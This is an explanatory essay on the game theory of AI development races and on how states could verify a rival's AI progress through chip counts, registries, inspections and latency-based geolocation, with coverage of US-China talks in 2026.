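# Verifying a rival's AI development: how monitoring changes the incentive to rush deployment

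## What rivals cannot see, and what verification would show them

An AI race is a competition between companies or states to build the most capable AI, in which each side expects a large reward for getting there first. The reward may be profit, military advantage or both. If a developer releases a new system too early, criminals may use it to attack infrastructure or make biological weapons, or the developer may lose control of it. Testing and safety research reduce these dangers but take time, and a developer in a race may think it cannot spare that time.

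How much time a laboratory has depends on its rivals, whose progress it usually cannot see well. A laboratory that believes its nearest competitor is a month behind has more reason to hurry than one that believes the gap is two years. In *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*, Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) quote US Vice President JD Vance on whether the United States would pause AI development if the risks became intolerable. He said he did not know, because China might not pause too. They treat his answer as a case of the assurance dilemma, in which two adversaries may both want an agreement but fail to reach one because neither can tell whether the other will keep its word.

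Verification is the proposed remedy. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) uses a small model to examine what two rivals stand to gain from restraint. Two firms each choose a speed of development at every moment, from zero (pausing) to one (racing). Safety knowledge advances on its own at a fixed speed *g*, between zero and one, so firms that race for long enough will outrun it. Once the more capable firm passes this safety threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster, which would end their profits for good. The risk never falls as that firm moves further past the threshold. Before a disaster, a firm's profit rises at rate α with its own capability and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's.

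If both firms race, their profits grow at α − β. If both keep exactly to the safety threshold, profits grow at only *g*(α − β), but the firms run no risk. With future profits discounted at rate *r*, and today's profit set at 1, pacing together is worth 1/(*r* − *g*(α − β)). Racing together is worth 1/(*r* − (α − β) + λ), where λ is the constant disaster risk that would do the same damage to the firms' prospects as the changing risk they actually face. Pacing is therefore better for the firms jointly when λ exceeds (1 − *g*)(α − β). For example, if racing makes profits grow by 4 per cent a year and safety work moves at half the racing speed (*g* = 0.5), pacing lowers profit growth by two percentage points a year, and is the better joint course if racing carries an effective disaster risk above 2 per cent a year.

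That comparison covers only what the firms do together. One firm may do even better by racing while the other holds back. Fudenberg and Koh find that the firms race when risk is low. When risk is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium (a pattern of play in which neither firm gains by changing course alone). In a middle range, racing and pacing are both equilibria, and the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do.

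### Position and conduct

Suppose two people want the same house. A careful buyer pays for a two-week survey before he makes an offer. He does not know whether the other buyer has already made one, which game theorists call imperfect information because players cannot see all of each other's earlier moves. He also does not know how much she can afford, which is her private information. Either gap may be enough to make him skip the survey and risk buying a house with rotten beams, even if she lost interest a week ago. Strategic uncertainty in an AI race has the same two parts: not knowing how far a rival has got and not knowing what it will do next. The AI case is worse in one respect, because the disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model hits both firms, whichever one skipped the checks.

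An AI developer can likewise conceal its position, meaning how capable its systems are, or its conduct, meaning whether it is advancing, pausing or deploying. In the model, a firm's capability is its starting capability plus the sum of its past speeds, so an observer who knew where a rival started and watched every move since could work out its current position.

Measuring a rival's progress does not necessarily show whether it is racing now. Suppose two measurements a month apart show that a rival has made half the progress it would make in a month at full speed. It may have raced for two weeks and then stopped, or paused for two weeks and still be racing today. The measurements cannot distinguish these cases, and the difference matters a great deal to someone who must decide this week whether to deploy.

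Formal models of the race make different assumptions about whether developers can observe a rival's position and conduct. In the basic version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, each firm always sees the other's capability, and so sees its conduct too. In a second version, a firm keeps new capability internal for a fixed time, and its rival learns of it only at deployment. Pacing is then harder to sustain, because a firm that breaks away can build a larger lead before the other responds. Emery-Xu and colleagues (2024), whose work Fudenberg and Koh summarise, instead study how uncertainty about position affects developers' investment in safety. A result about one kind of ignorance need not apply to the other, and a monitoring scheme that removes one may not remove the other.

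### Watching a rival and checking its claims

Monitoring, in the broad sense, is any gathering of evidence about a rival's AI development. Some of it needs no consent, such as photographing data centres from orbit, tracking chip purchases or recruiting an informant. Verification is narrower. It uses evidence to check a specific claim or commitment, for instance that a developer has trained no model above a certain size. In an agreed scheme, the party being checked, called the prover, cooperates with the party that checks it, called the verifier.

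Cooperating with verification also helps the government being checked. If it has paused development but a foreign intelligence service fails to notice, it gains nothing from the pause and has no good way to correct the mistake without an agreed check. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* lists building confidence as a purpose of verification, alongside detecting and deterring violations.

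However, consent to verification is hard to get. States restrict information because they fear that others will exploit weaknesses in their industrial or military systems, and companies do so because they fear losing the insights that give them an advantage (Harack 2026, *AI Verification*). The UN Scientific Advisory Board warns that even a data centre's location or total capacity could reveal strategically sensitive information.

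Harack's answer draws on privacy-preserving computation. Both parties inspect a program, and the prover then runs it on its own secret data. The verifier sees only the result and proof that the right program ran on the right data. The nonprofit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated an exchange of this kind with private data from more than one organisation, and Harack thinks companies and oversight bodies could use the approach at scale now. He would not trust it with state secrets, because the commercial hardware involved was not designed to withstand a determined attack by the United States or China. He expects a more robust system to need a few years of research, engineering and policymaking. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports much wider disagreement among experts about building checks into the chips themselves for use between states. The most optimistic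 expect production at scale within two years for tens of millions of dollars, while the most pessimistic think it impossible.

A check can also come before or after a violation. In one scheme the Board describes, a developer must give notice before it trains a highly capable model, and the company that rents out the computing power confirms the notice before granting access. A developer that skips this step cannot start training unless it has another source of chips. An inspection of last month's records can find a violation only after it has happened, which helps if the other side can still act on what it learns.

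Nuclear inspectors check for violations after the fact. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse explain that inspectors estimate a state's breakout time, the time it would need to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb, and visit often enough to catch an attempt. AI has no dependable equivalent of breakout time, because new capabilities can appear with little warning. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse conclude that an AI agreement must prevent violations as well as deter them, and they favour chips that block forbidden computations. That conclusion depends on their premise that a single violation could do catastrophic harm. Where a secret advance takes months to become decisive, a check after the fact may still catch it in time.

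### Why compute is the usual thing to measure

Most verification proposals begin with compute, the processing capacity used to train and run AI systems. Specialised chips called AI accelerators supply most of it. The alternatives are harder to verify. Data and algorithms are easy to copy and leave little for an inspector to find, and nobody can yet read a model's inner workings reliably enough to prove anything about them to an outsider.

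The UN Scientific Advisory Board gives several reasons for focusing verification on AI chips. Frontier systems need huge amounts of compute, and the amount used to train them has roughly doubled every six months for a decade. The chips are physical objects in large data centres, so they are easier to spot than a file. A government can withhold them, which it cannot do with a published algorithm. Inspectors can count them and measure their speed, their memory and the connections between them. Few companies make them, and one manufacturer, TSMC, produces about 90 per cent of the most advanced AI chips, so a verification system would need the agreement of relatively few firms.

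Compute therefore has roughly the same role in AI agreements as uranium has in nuclear ones, a comparison that Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse make and then qualify. An inspector can measure how enriched a stockpile of uranium is and tell whether it suits a power station or a bomb. But a chip used for a month on a forbidden training run looks the same afterwards as one used to answer customers' questions. The UN Scientific Advisory Board adds that a developer can escape checks that depend on the hardware's location by renting capacity in another country.

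A chip count is thus only the first step in the inference. Suppose inspectors find 100,000 accelerators, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, and a training run uses 40 per cent of that capacity. In 100 days the chips could carry out about 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP. (One FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on decimal numbers, and the size of a training run is usually measured in total FLOP.) This is the upper limit for one such run, and it covers only the chips that the inspectors found.

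To learn how much of that capacity went into training, the verifier needs evidence about workloads, the jobs that the chips ran, including records of past workloads that the prover cannot secretly alter. The verifier can use evidence about chips and workloads to estimate how capable the rival's systems are, though Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse caution that the relationship between training compute and performance is poorly understood. The estimate must then change what leaders on the other side believe about their rival, and they may distrust it or the people who produced it. Those leaders then decide whether to deploy or wait. An error at any earlier step can affect that decision, and even an accurate chip count won't slow a race unless it changes someone's mind.

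### Proposals and agreements in 2026

In July 2026 an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urged the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing frontier AI. More than 1,300 computer scientists signed it, according to Fudenberg and Koh. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay that argued for slower development so that safety research and institutions could catch up. One of its proposed measures was to embed outside evaluators in the laboratories. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced support. Critics objected that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already ahead.

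The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of their trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), which reported on a briefing by China's commerce ministry. After President Trump and President Xi met in Washington later that month, both governments announced a continuing dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House promised the next exchange "by November 2026" and Beijing promised it "in November 2026", according to the official texts quoted in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com Staff, 2026).

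An incident channel falls short of verification because it carries one government's own account of something that has gone wrong. The announcement gives the other government no way to check that account or to learn how far its rival's AI development has progressed. Paul Triolo, a China specialist interviewed in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said that to set up even this reporting, each government would first need domestic rules requiring its large AI companies to report serious incidents, and the two would then have to agree on a threshold for telling each other.

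Expectations for the November exchange were similarly modest. *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, by the Chinese commentary account 玉渊谭天, named three likely subjects: a common grading of AI risks, procedures for reporting incidents, and a wider international setting for AI governance. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, expected the two sides to compare good practice in testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Neither list included checking each other's AI development. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場* dated the exchange 27 November, and on 24 November Caixin's opinion article *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described it as upcoming. Whether the meeting took place remains unconfirmed.

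Trump and Xi met again in November, in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* noted that no written statement from the talks contained the agreement. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* pointed out that neither government has publicly explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

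None of these arrangements lets the United States or China verify the other's AI development, and as of late November 2026 neither government had announced one that would. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told reporters before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future".

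## How an unseen rival brings deployment forward

When neither side can check the other's progress, each has to guess whether its rival is about to deploy. A side that expects to come second may deploy early to avoid this, which game theorists call preemption. *The Suicide Region* (Tan, 2025) models such a race between two states to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do any mental work a person can do.

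In a paper revised in May 2026, the finance researcher Tan asks why the United States and China are speeding up AI development even though Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have both put the chance of catastrophic failure at about 20 per cent. Under standard investment theory, a firm should delay an irreversible decision while the outcome is very uncertain, because waiting may prevent an expensive mistake. Even in a patent race, enough uncertainty can lead every firm to hold back. Tan argues that the two states are not holding back because waiting does not protect a state from its rival's mistakes. If the rival deploys an unsafe system, the disaster reaches everyone, including the state that waited.

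### Why the size of the catastrophe drops out

Tan's model has five main quantities:

- *V* is the value of the AI system if it works safely.
- *I* is the cost of deploying it.
- *D* is the loss that each side suffers if the system goes catastrophically wrong.
- *S* is the share of *V* that goes to the side that did not deploy. Tan expects it to be close to zero.
- π is the probability that deployment is safe.

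Safety research raises π over time. Tan sets π at 1 − e<sup>−λτ</sup>, where τ is the time spent on research and λ is how quickly research raises π. A system deployed with no research is almost certain to fail, and each extra month of research raises π less than the month before.

The leader is the side that deploys first. Its expected payoff is

(1 − *S*)π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*

The follower pays no deployment cost, but it still bears the catastrophe if the leader's system fails. Its expected payoff is

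*S*π*V* − (1 − π)*D*

Both payoffs contain the expected catastrophe, (1 − π)*D*. When Tan sets them equal to find where leading becomes better than following, that term cancels and leaves (1 − 2*S*)π*V* = *I*. Leading is therefore better once *V* exceeds

*I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π)

Tan calls this the preemption threshold. It applies when *S* is below one half, since two sides that split the value equally gain nothing by being first. The threshold does not depend on *D*, so the severity of a catastrophe does not affect a state's choice between leading and following.

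A state can prefer leading to following and still expect to lose by it. Tan's survival threshold is the value at which the leader breaks even:

(*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π)

He calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where deploying has a negative expected payoff but following a rival has a worse one.

For example, let *I* = 10, π = 0.5, *S* = 0 and *D* = 100. The preemption threshold is 10/0.5 = 20, and the survival threshold is (10 + 50)/0.5 = 120. A system worth *V* = 60 lies between them. The leader expects 30 − 50 − 10 = −30, while the follower expects −50. In Tan's account, a rational state deploys because losing 30 is better than losing 50. Together, the two states expect to lose 80. Tan also derives a deployment threshold for a planner who counts both sides' losses, which is 220 with these numbers.

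Tan concludes that a "warning shot", a limited AI disaster that persuades everyone the danger is greater than they thought, would not by itself slow the race. If the warning doubled *D* to 200, the survival threshold would rise from 120 to 220, but the preemption threshold would stay at 20.

He contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A state that refrains from a first nuclear strike can expect the peace to continue, so he sets its payoff from waiting at roughly zero. A more destructive war therefore makes a first strike less attractive. In his AGI race, a state that waits still faces the catastrophe.

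The cancellation depends on both sides suffering equally. Tan therefore proposes that a developer post a deposit before deploying and forfeit it if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. Only the leader would bear this cost. He calculates that the deposit would have to equal 2*D* to raise the preemption threshold to the planner's, and admits that nobody could post twice the cost of a global catastrophe. A smaller deposit would still raise the threshold somewhat, but someone would have to verify whether the developer met the safety standard.

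### Two corrections to the suicide region

Tan's condition for the existence of the suicide region is wrong. He writes that it exists when *D* exceeds (π*V*(1 − 2*S*) − *I*)/(1 − π). But the region is a range of values of *V*, so whether it exists cannot depend on one particular *V*. It exists when the preemption threshold is lower than the survival threshold:

*I* / ((1 − 2*S*)π) < (*I* + (1 − π)*D*) / ((1 − *S*)π)

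For *S* below one half, multiplying out and collecting terms gives

*D* > *IS* / ((1 − 2*S*)(1 − π))

When the winner takes everything, *S* is zero and so is the right-hand side. Any positive loss then creates a suicide region, unless deployment is perfectly safe. In the example, if the loser kept a fifth of the value, *D* would have to exceed about 6.7 for the region to exist.

With *S* = 0, Tan's formula instead tests whether a particular *V* lies below the survival threshold. If *D* were only 30 in the example, his condition would imply no suicide region, because it would require *D* to exceed 40. Yet there would be a region between the thresholds of 20 and 50, and a system worth 60 would lie above it.

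The revised paper also has a sign error. The gap that grows with *D* is the survival threshold minus the preemption threshold. When *S* is zero, this gap equals (1 − π)*D*/π, which is 100 in the original example. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range in which Tan expects states to deploy at a loss.

### What a developer believes about its rival

Tan argues that uncertainty about a rival's progress is a main reason to hurry. He says reliable monitoring would reduce the pressure to rush while the rival is far from deployment, but could set off a final rush when the rival is close. He makes these claims in his discussion and does not derive them. His two basic payoffs do not depend on how close the rival is or how likely it is to deploy.

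The comparison between leading and following also leaves out the possibility that nobody deploys. In that case both sides get 0, which is better than −30 or −50.

A simple extension, which is not in Tan's paper, adds the developer's belief about its rival. Let *q* be the probability the developer assigns to its rival deploying while it waits. Waiting yields −50 if the rival deploys and 0 otherwise, or −50*q* on average, while deploying yields −30. Deploying is better only when −30 is greater than −50*q*, or when *q* exceeds 0.6, so a developer that thinks its rival is as likely to deploy as not should wait.

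With *S* = 0, the same reasoning gives a deployment threshold for any belief:

*V* > (*I* + (1 − *q*)(1 − π)*D*) / π

In the example, a developer deploys if its system is worth more than 120 − 100*q*, where *q* is the probability it assigns to its rival deploying. The threshold is 120 if the developer is sure its rival will hold back and 20 if it is sure its rival will deploy. These are Tan's survival and preemption thresholds. Being unable to see the rival brings deployment forward by raising *q*, and each rise of ten percentage points lowers the threshold by 10.

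The catastrophe also matters again, because *D* stays in the formula unless the developer is certain that its rival will deploy. If a warning shot doubled *D* to 200, a developer with a system worth 60 would rush only if *q* exceeded 0.8. Tan's pessimism about warning shots therefore holds fully only when each side treats the other's deployment as inevitable.

The figure of 0.6 depends on assumptions that favor rushing, including that a developer that rushes will deploy first. If two rushing developers each have an even chance of leading, rushing against a rival that also rushes yields −40, and *q* must exceed 0.75 to justify rushing. Time for more research may also be valuable. If that research would raise π to 0.75, the leader's payoff would become 45 − 25 − 10 = 10. A developer that was certain to finish the research and then lead, unless its rival deployed first, would rush only if *q*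 exceeded two thirds.

Distrust of the rival's safety work pushes the other way. Tan does model this belief, in what he calls the "Saviour's Trap". If a developer gives its own system a 0.5 chance of being safe but its rival's only 0.3, its loss from being beaten becomes 70, and the required *q* falls from 0.6 to about 0.43. In Tan's own comparison, *D* no longer cancels, and a larger *D* gives the developer more reason to lead, so developers who most fear a catastrophe may hurry the most if they also think their rival is careless.

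Ignorance does not always raise *q*. A government may wrongly believe that a rival is about to deploy, or fail to notice one that is. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) include hidden capabilities in their model and find that revealing them can reduce or increase the danger.

### When restraint is stable

*A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a study from the American policy research organisation RAND, allows both sides to hold back. Two countries choose at the same time between a baseline pace of development and an accelerated one that neglects risk. Exactly one of them will develop AGI. That country receives a payoff of *A*, and the other receives *B*. If they choose the same pace, each has an even chance of winning. If only one accelerates, the slower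 country still wins with probability *x*, less than one half. If either accelerates, both lose *c*, which represents the harm from a catastrophe.

Accelerating alone therefore raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). When this gain exceeds *c*, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other does, each country does better by accelerating, but both would be better off if both held back. When *c* exceeds the gain, mutual restraint is stable, because a country that accelerated alone would lose more from the added danger than it gained in expected prize. Mutual acceleration is also stable in this case, which Abraham and colleagues call a coordination game.

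Let *A* = 100, *B* = 20, *x* = 0.25 and *c* = 30. The gain from accelerating alone is 0.25 × 80 = 20, less than the catastrophe cost of 30. If both countries hold back, each expects 60, and a country that accelerates alone expects only 50, so neither has a reason to accelerate. But if its rival accelerates, a country expects 10 from holding back and 30 from accelerating. With these payoffs, a country should therefore hold back if it expects its rival to do the same, and accelerate if it expects its rival to accelerate. If the catastrophe cost were 10 instead of 30, the countries would be in a prisoner's dilemma, and trust would no longer be enough to make them hold back.

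These results are closer to Tan's than they first appear. Once the rival accelerates, a country incurs *c* whatever it does, so *c* cancels just as *D* does. Abraham and colleagues do not add the same belief *q* to the RAND game, but doing so gives a rule that also fits Tan's example with *S* = 0. Rushing is the better choice when *q* exceeds 1 minus the ratio of the gain from rushing to the shared loss. In the RAND game this threshold is 1 − 20/30, or one third. In Tan's example the gain is π*V* − *I* = 20 and the shared loss is (1 − π)*D* = 50, so the threshold is 1 − 20/50, or 0.6, as before.

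If waiting is an option and *S* is zero, Tan's example contains both of the games that Abraham and colleagues describe. Which one the states are playing depends on *V*:

| Value of *V* | Better choice if the rival waits | Better choice if the rival is about to deploy | Situation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 20 | Wait | Wait | No reason to race |
| 20 to 120 | Wait | Deploy | Coordination game |
| 120 to 220 | Deploy | Deploy | Prisoner's dilemma |
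| Above 220 | Deploy | Deploy | Deployment benefits the two sides jointly, on average |

The suicide region is the coordination game in the second row, where evidence that the rival is holding back can change a developer's decision. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, such evidence cannot change the decision, because the developer would deploy even if it knew its rival was waiting.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, similarly describe the race to superintelligence as a trust dilemma rather than a prisoner's dilemma. They assume that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage and that states put survival first. They argue that these assumptions, which are often used to justify an American race, also make the race too dangerous to want, since it raises the risks of war between great powers and of losing control of the system.

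However, waiting in the coordination game is worth 0 only if nobody deploys later either. Suppose *V* stays at 60 while safety research raises π. When π reaches about 0.69, the leader breaks even, so both states will want to deploy, but whichever comes second expects to lose about 31. Each would therefore rather deploy a day earlier, at a tiny expected loss, than risk being beaten. The other can foresee this and move a day before that. If both can deploy at any time and both know it, this reasoning moves deployment earlier until leading and following are equally bad. At that point π is only one sixth, and each state expects to lose about 83.

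This reasoning is the best defence of Tan's decision to compare only leading with following. It doesn't require any uncertainty, so two states that see each other perfectly can still race to disaster. It fails if one state knows that its rival cannot yet deploy, or if an agreement prevents the final rush to deploy.

Abraham and colleagues also study a race that lasts for many rounds. In each round, AGI fails to arrive with probability *p*, and the countries earn interim returns from ordinary AI progress. If each country must choose one pace and keep to it, restraint can survive even in the prisoner's dilemma, but only if slow development earns more in the meantime than accelerating alone. With a gain of 20 and a catastrophe loss of 10, this interim advantage would have to exceed about 1.1 per round if *p* is 0.9, and 10 if *p* is 0.5. This condition is hard to meet, since a faster developer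 would normally have better products to sell.

Countries that can react to each other can also sustain restraint through a threat. Both hold back until one accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. If AGI is unlikely to arrive in any one round, this threat can work as long as mutual restraint gives higher payoffs before AGI arrives than mutual acceleration does. But a country can carry out the threat only if it can detect that its rival has accelerated. Abraham and colleagues therefore treat verification as a condition of cooperation. They assume that both countries know all the payoffs, risks and probabilities, so their equations do not include imperfect detection or private information.

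### The fear of a German bomb

The Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bombs, began partly because of a mistaken belief about a rival. Chemists in Berlin split the uranium atom in 1938. In August 1939 Albert Einstein, urged by the physicist Leo Szilard, warned President Roosevelt by letter that Germany might build an atomic bomb. The American Museum of Natural History's *The Manhattan Project* credits the letter with helping to start the project, though work went slowly until research in 1940 and 1941 showed that a bomb was feasible.

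Germany had concluded by late 1942 that an attempt to build a bomb would probably fail, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *The Race for the Bomb*. Its scientists kept working, but it never built an industrial effort on the American scale. The Americans did not know this. Their scientists' fear of a German bomb had peaked in the middle of that year, just as the United States moved from research to production, and it persisted because the physicist Werner Heisenberg was working for the Nazis.

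Emery-Xu and colleagues think that the project put speed ahead of safety partly because the US government did not know how far Germany had got. The physicist Edward Teller worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth, and he privately urged the government to delay for more calculations and tests. The project's scientists showed that such a disaster was improbable, but some worry remained until the first bomb test in July 1945.

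General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, sent a team called the Alsos Mission to find out. In November 1944 it captured documents in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no atomic weapons and was far behind in reactor research. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes the mission's scientific leader, Samuel Goudsmit, noting that this was eight months before the first American test.

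Einstein told *Newsweek* in 1947 that if he had known the Germans would fail, he "would have done nothing". (Emery-Xu and colleagues mistakenly say he wrote this to Roosevelt, who had died in 1945.) In the extended model, his estimate of *q* had been much too high. But his remark is evidence only about his own choice, and the government had other reasons to build the bomb.

The events after Strasbourg are harder to reconcile with the idea that better information stops a race. A few people did change their minds, including the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who asked to leave the project once it was clear that Germany had abandoned its own. Fear of Germany helps explain why the project began and why it hurried, but the work continued after that fear ended. The United States tested its bomb two months after Germany surrendered and used two more against Japan in August. By then its leaders wanted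 the bomb for the war with Japan.

The United States then made the opposite mistake. In September 1949, the historian Houghton recounts, American intelligence was shocked to discover that the Soviet Union had exploded an atomic bomb.

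## Finding, counting and locating the chips

To avoid racing a rival that is far behind in AI or overlooking one that is close, a government can start by counting the rival's chips. Most AI developers use graphics processing units (GPUs) as accelerators. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) splits the work of monitoring chips into three problems. Inspectors must keep the chips they supervise from being used to break an agreement, bring every newly made chip under supervision, and find existing chips that nobody has declared.

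Koopmanschap and Barten, of the Existential Risk Observatory, sorted the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements by whether they deal with chips already under supervision, new chips or undeclared chips. The proposals concentrate on chips already under supervision. Koopmanschap and Barten expect inspectors, tamper-proof cameras and checks on workloads to be enough for these, because inspectors who are still in doubt can cut the power. They also think governments can keep track of new chips, since in the worst case governments could halt production at the few plants that matter. There is no such last resort for undeclared chips, because governments can't shut down a data centre they haven't found.

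These judgements cover only technical feasibility and assume that inspectors can enter every declared site. Koopmanschap and Barten do not work out how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) advise verifiers to track chips rather than rely on finding secret data centres. The world has tens of thousands of data centres, and only a small fraction are likely to hold AI chips. Developers are also getting better at spreading one training run over several sites, so a search for one enormous building may miss the run.

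### Production and sales records

Fewer than 20 plants fabricate the most advanced AI chips, according to Scher and Thiergart. Three companies make the high-bandwidth memory these chips need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest features. A verifier with access to these companies' production and sales records could estimate how many chips exist and who first bought them. It could also check the companies' records against each other, because a manufacturer that under-reported its chips would have to account for the extra memory it had bought.

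Koopmanschap and Barten report a count by the research organisation Epoch AI, which put the world's stock of frontier AI chips at 20.2 million. Epoch traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million unaccounted for. They treat this figure as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and elsewhere put the number of chips without a known owner at hundreds of thousands to millions.

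A monitor may know who owns a chip without knowing which building it is in. Epoch has identified facilities that house only about 3 million of the 20.2 million chips in the stock, or 15 per cent, though it looked only for large sites. Even a count accurate to within 1 per cent could be off by about 200,000 chips.

Sales records also lose their usefulness when buyers resell the chips. Mollman (2026), in *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, quotes Nvidia's chief executive telling senators on 3 December: "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." He blamed "our customers' customers' customer", according to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Huang also said that Nvidia had stopped selling to Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company, after Nvidia could not carry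 out some shipment inspections, but that it had found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips. The US Justice Department is investigating.

Several of the figures American officials cite for chip smuggling are in dollars. *Chips smuggling bill clears US Senate* reports that Senator Mike Rounds's office referred to at least eight Chinese networks with transactions above $100 million each. Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling* reports that the Justice Department charged three people in March 2026 over an alleged conspiracy to smuggle billions of dollars' worth of chips. At an assumed price of $40,000 a chip, each billion dollars would buy 25,000 chips. These cases can't give a total because they include only the smuggling that someone noticed.

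The largest allegation is that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, used front companies to obtain more than 2 million chips from their manufacturer, TSMC, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. If so, TSMC's own records listed the wrong buyer.

Chips made in Chinese factories are even harder for an American verifier to count. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), an opinion piece by a former congressman who opposes new chip controls. The figure has no error range and covers only one company's shipments, which may include chips made earlier. A 20 per cent error either way would be about 114,000 chips. Inspectors inside the plants could reduce the error. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a scheme in which any plant that inspectors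 could not track would have to stop production. They do not expect secret plants to replace that production soon, because a factory for frontier chips is too large and complex to build covertly today.

### Registries and inspections

A registry is a list of chips, each with a unique identity, an owner and a location. Scher and Thiergart propose that states declare every data centre that holds AI chips, count the chips and update the list whenever one is sold or moved. Inspectors then visit and check that a random sample of the listed chips is present.

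Inspectors can check a fairly small sample. If 5 per cent of a site's chips are missing, inspectors who look for 60 randomly chosen chips have about a 95 per cent chance of finding that at least one is missing. If only 1 per cent are missing, they need to look for about 300 for the same chance. On a site with 10,000 chips, 1 per cent is still 100 chips, so a verifier has to decide in advance how large a loss it can tolerate.

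Inspections show where chips were on the day of the visit. Scher and Thiergart suggest using cameras and perimeter controls to monitor the chips between visits, and moving them into fewer buildings to make monitoring easier. They rate a registry as highly feasible within a year. The obstacle is political, since each state would have to let foreign inspectors into its most valuable data centres.

A registry cannot reveal unregistered chips, so the verifier can only estimate their number by subtracting the registered chips from its estimate of the total. Suppose factory records suggest that a country has 1 million chips, give or take 3 per cent, and the registry lists 950,000. Between 20,000 and 80,000 chips are then missing from the registry, and the records do not show whether they are broken, in a warehouse or running in a secret data centre.

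### Locating a chip by the delay of its reply

Inspectors cannot watch every chip all the time, but a chip with the right security features can help show where it is. A server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a private key, a secret code stored inside it, and sends back the result. This is a form of attestation, a signed statement by a device about itself. The signature identifies the chip, and the server measures how long the reply took.

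No signal travels faster than light, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ signal speed × round-trip time / 2

Light travels about 300,000 km a second in a vacuum. If a chip's reply arrives 10 milliseconds after the signal was sent, the chip is within 1,500 km of the sender. In optical fibre, light travels at about 200,000 km a second, which reduces the limit to 1,000 km. A verifier that cannot be sure the whole route was fibre should use the larger figure.

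Congestion, detours and the chip's own processing can only lengthen the delay, so a slow reply doesn't show that the chip is far away. A fast reply, however, can rule out whole countries. The Chinese island of Hainan is nearly 2,000 km from Singapore, so a chip there would need at least 13 milliseconds to answer a server in Singapore, and about 20 over fibre. A reply in 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is not in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland, though it may still be in Malaysia or Indonesia. Replies to several servers narrow the area, because the chip must be within range of all of them.

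The method's imprecision helps a state that wants to keep its sites secret. Scher and Thiergart note that the method may reveal only a chip's general location and does not require inspectors to enter the building.

However, the result is reliable only if the private key stays secret, because anyone who extracted it could have another device answer in the chip's place. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, has such a key, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that existing chips could withstand a determined state with physical access to them. In November 2024 they estimated that more secure chips would take at least two years to develop and more than another year to become a large part of the world's stock. A secure processor attached to existing chips, inside a case that destroys the chip if someone tampers with it, might take one to two years to develop and another to produce and install. Technicians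 would have to find the chips before they could install it. Each side would also want proof that the other had not built in a secret way to recover the key.

A chip that does not respond may be broken, switched off or stolen. Chips made without the feature for responding cannot be checked this way, so measuring response times helps a verifier keep track of chips it already knows about but does little to help it find others.

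### Location software and American law

Nvidia already has software that checks the location of some of its chips. On 30 November 2026 it said it would require "neoclouds" (newer firms that rent out AI computing) outside the United States to use its Fleet Intelligence tool. Martin (2026), in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*, reports that the tool covers more than 100,000 GPUs, about one for every 200 chips in Epoch's worldwide count. Operators could originally choose whether to join, and Nvidia said its GPUs contained no tracking hardware or kill switches, according to PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs*.

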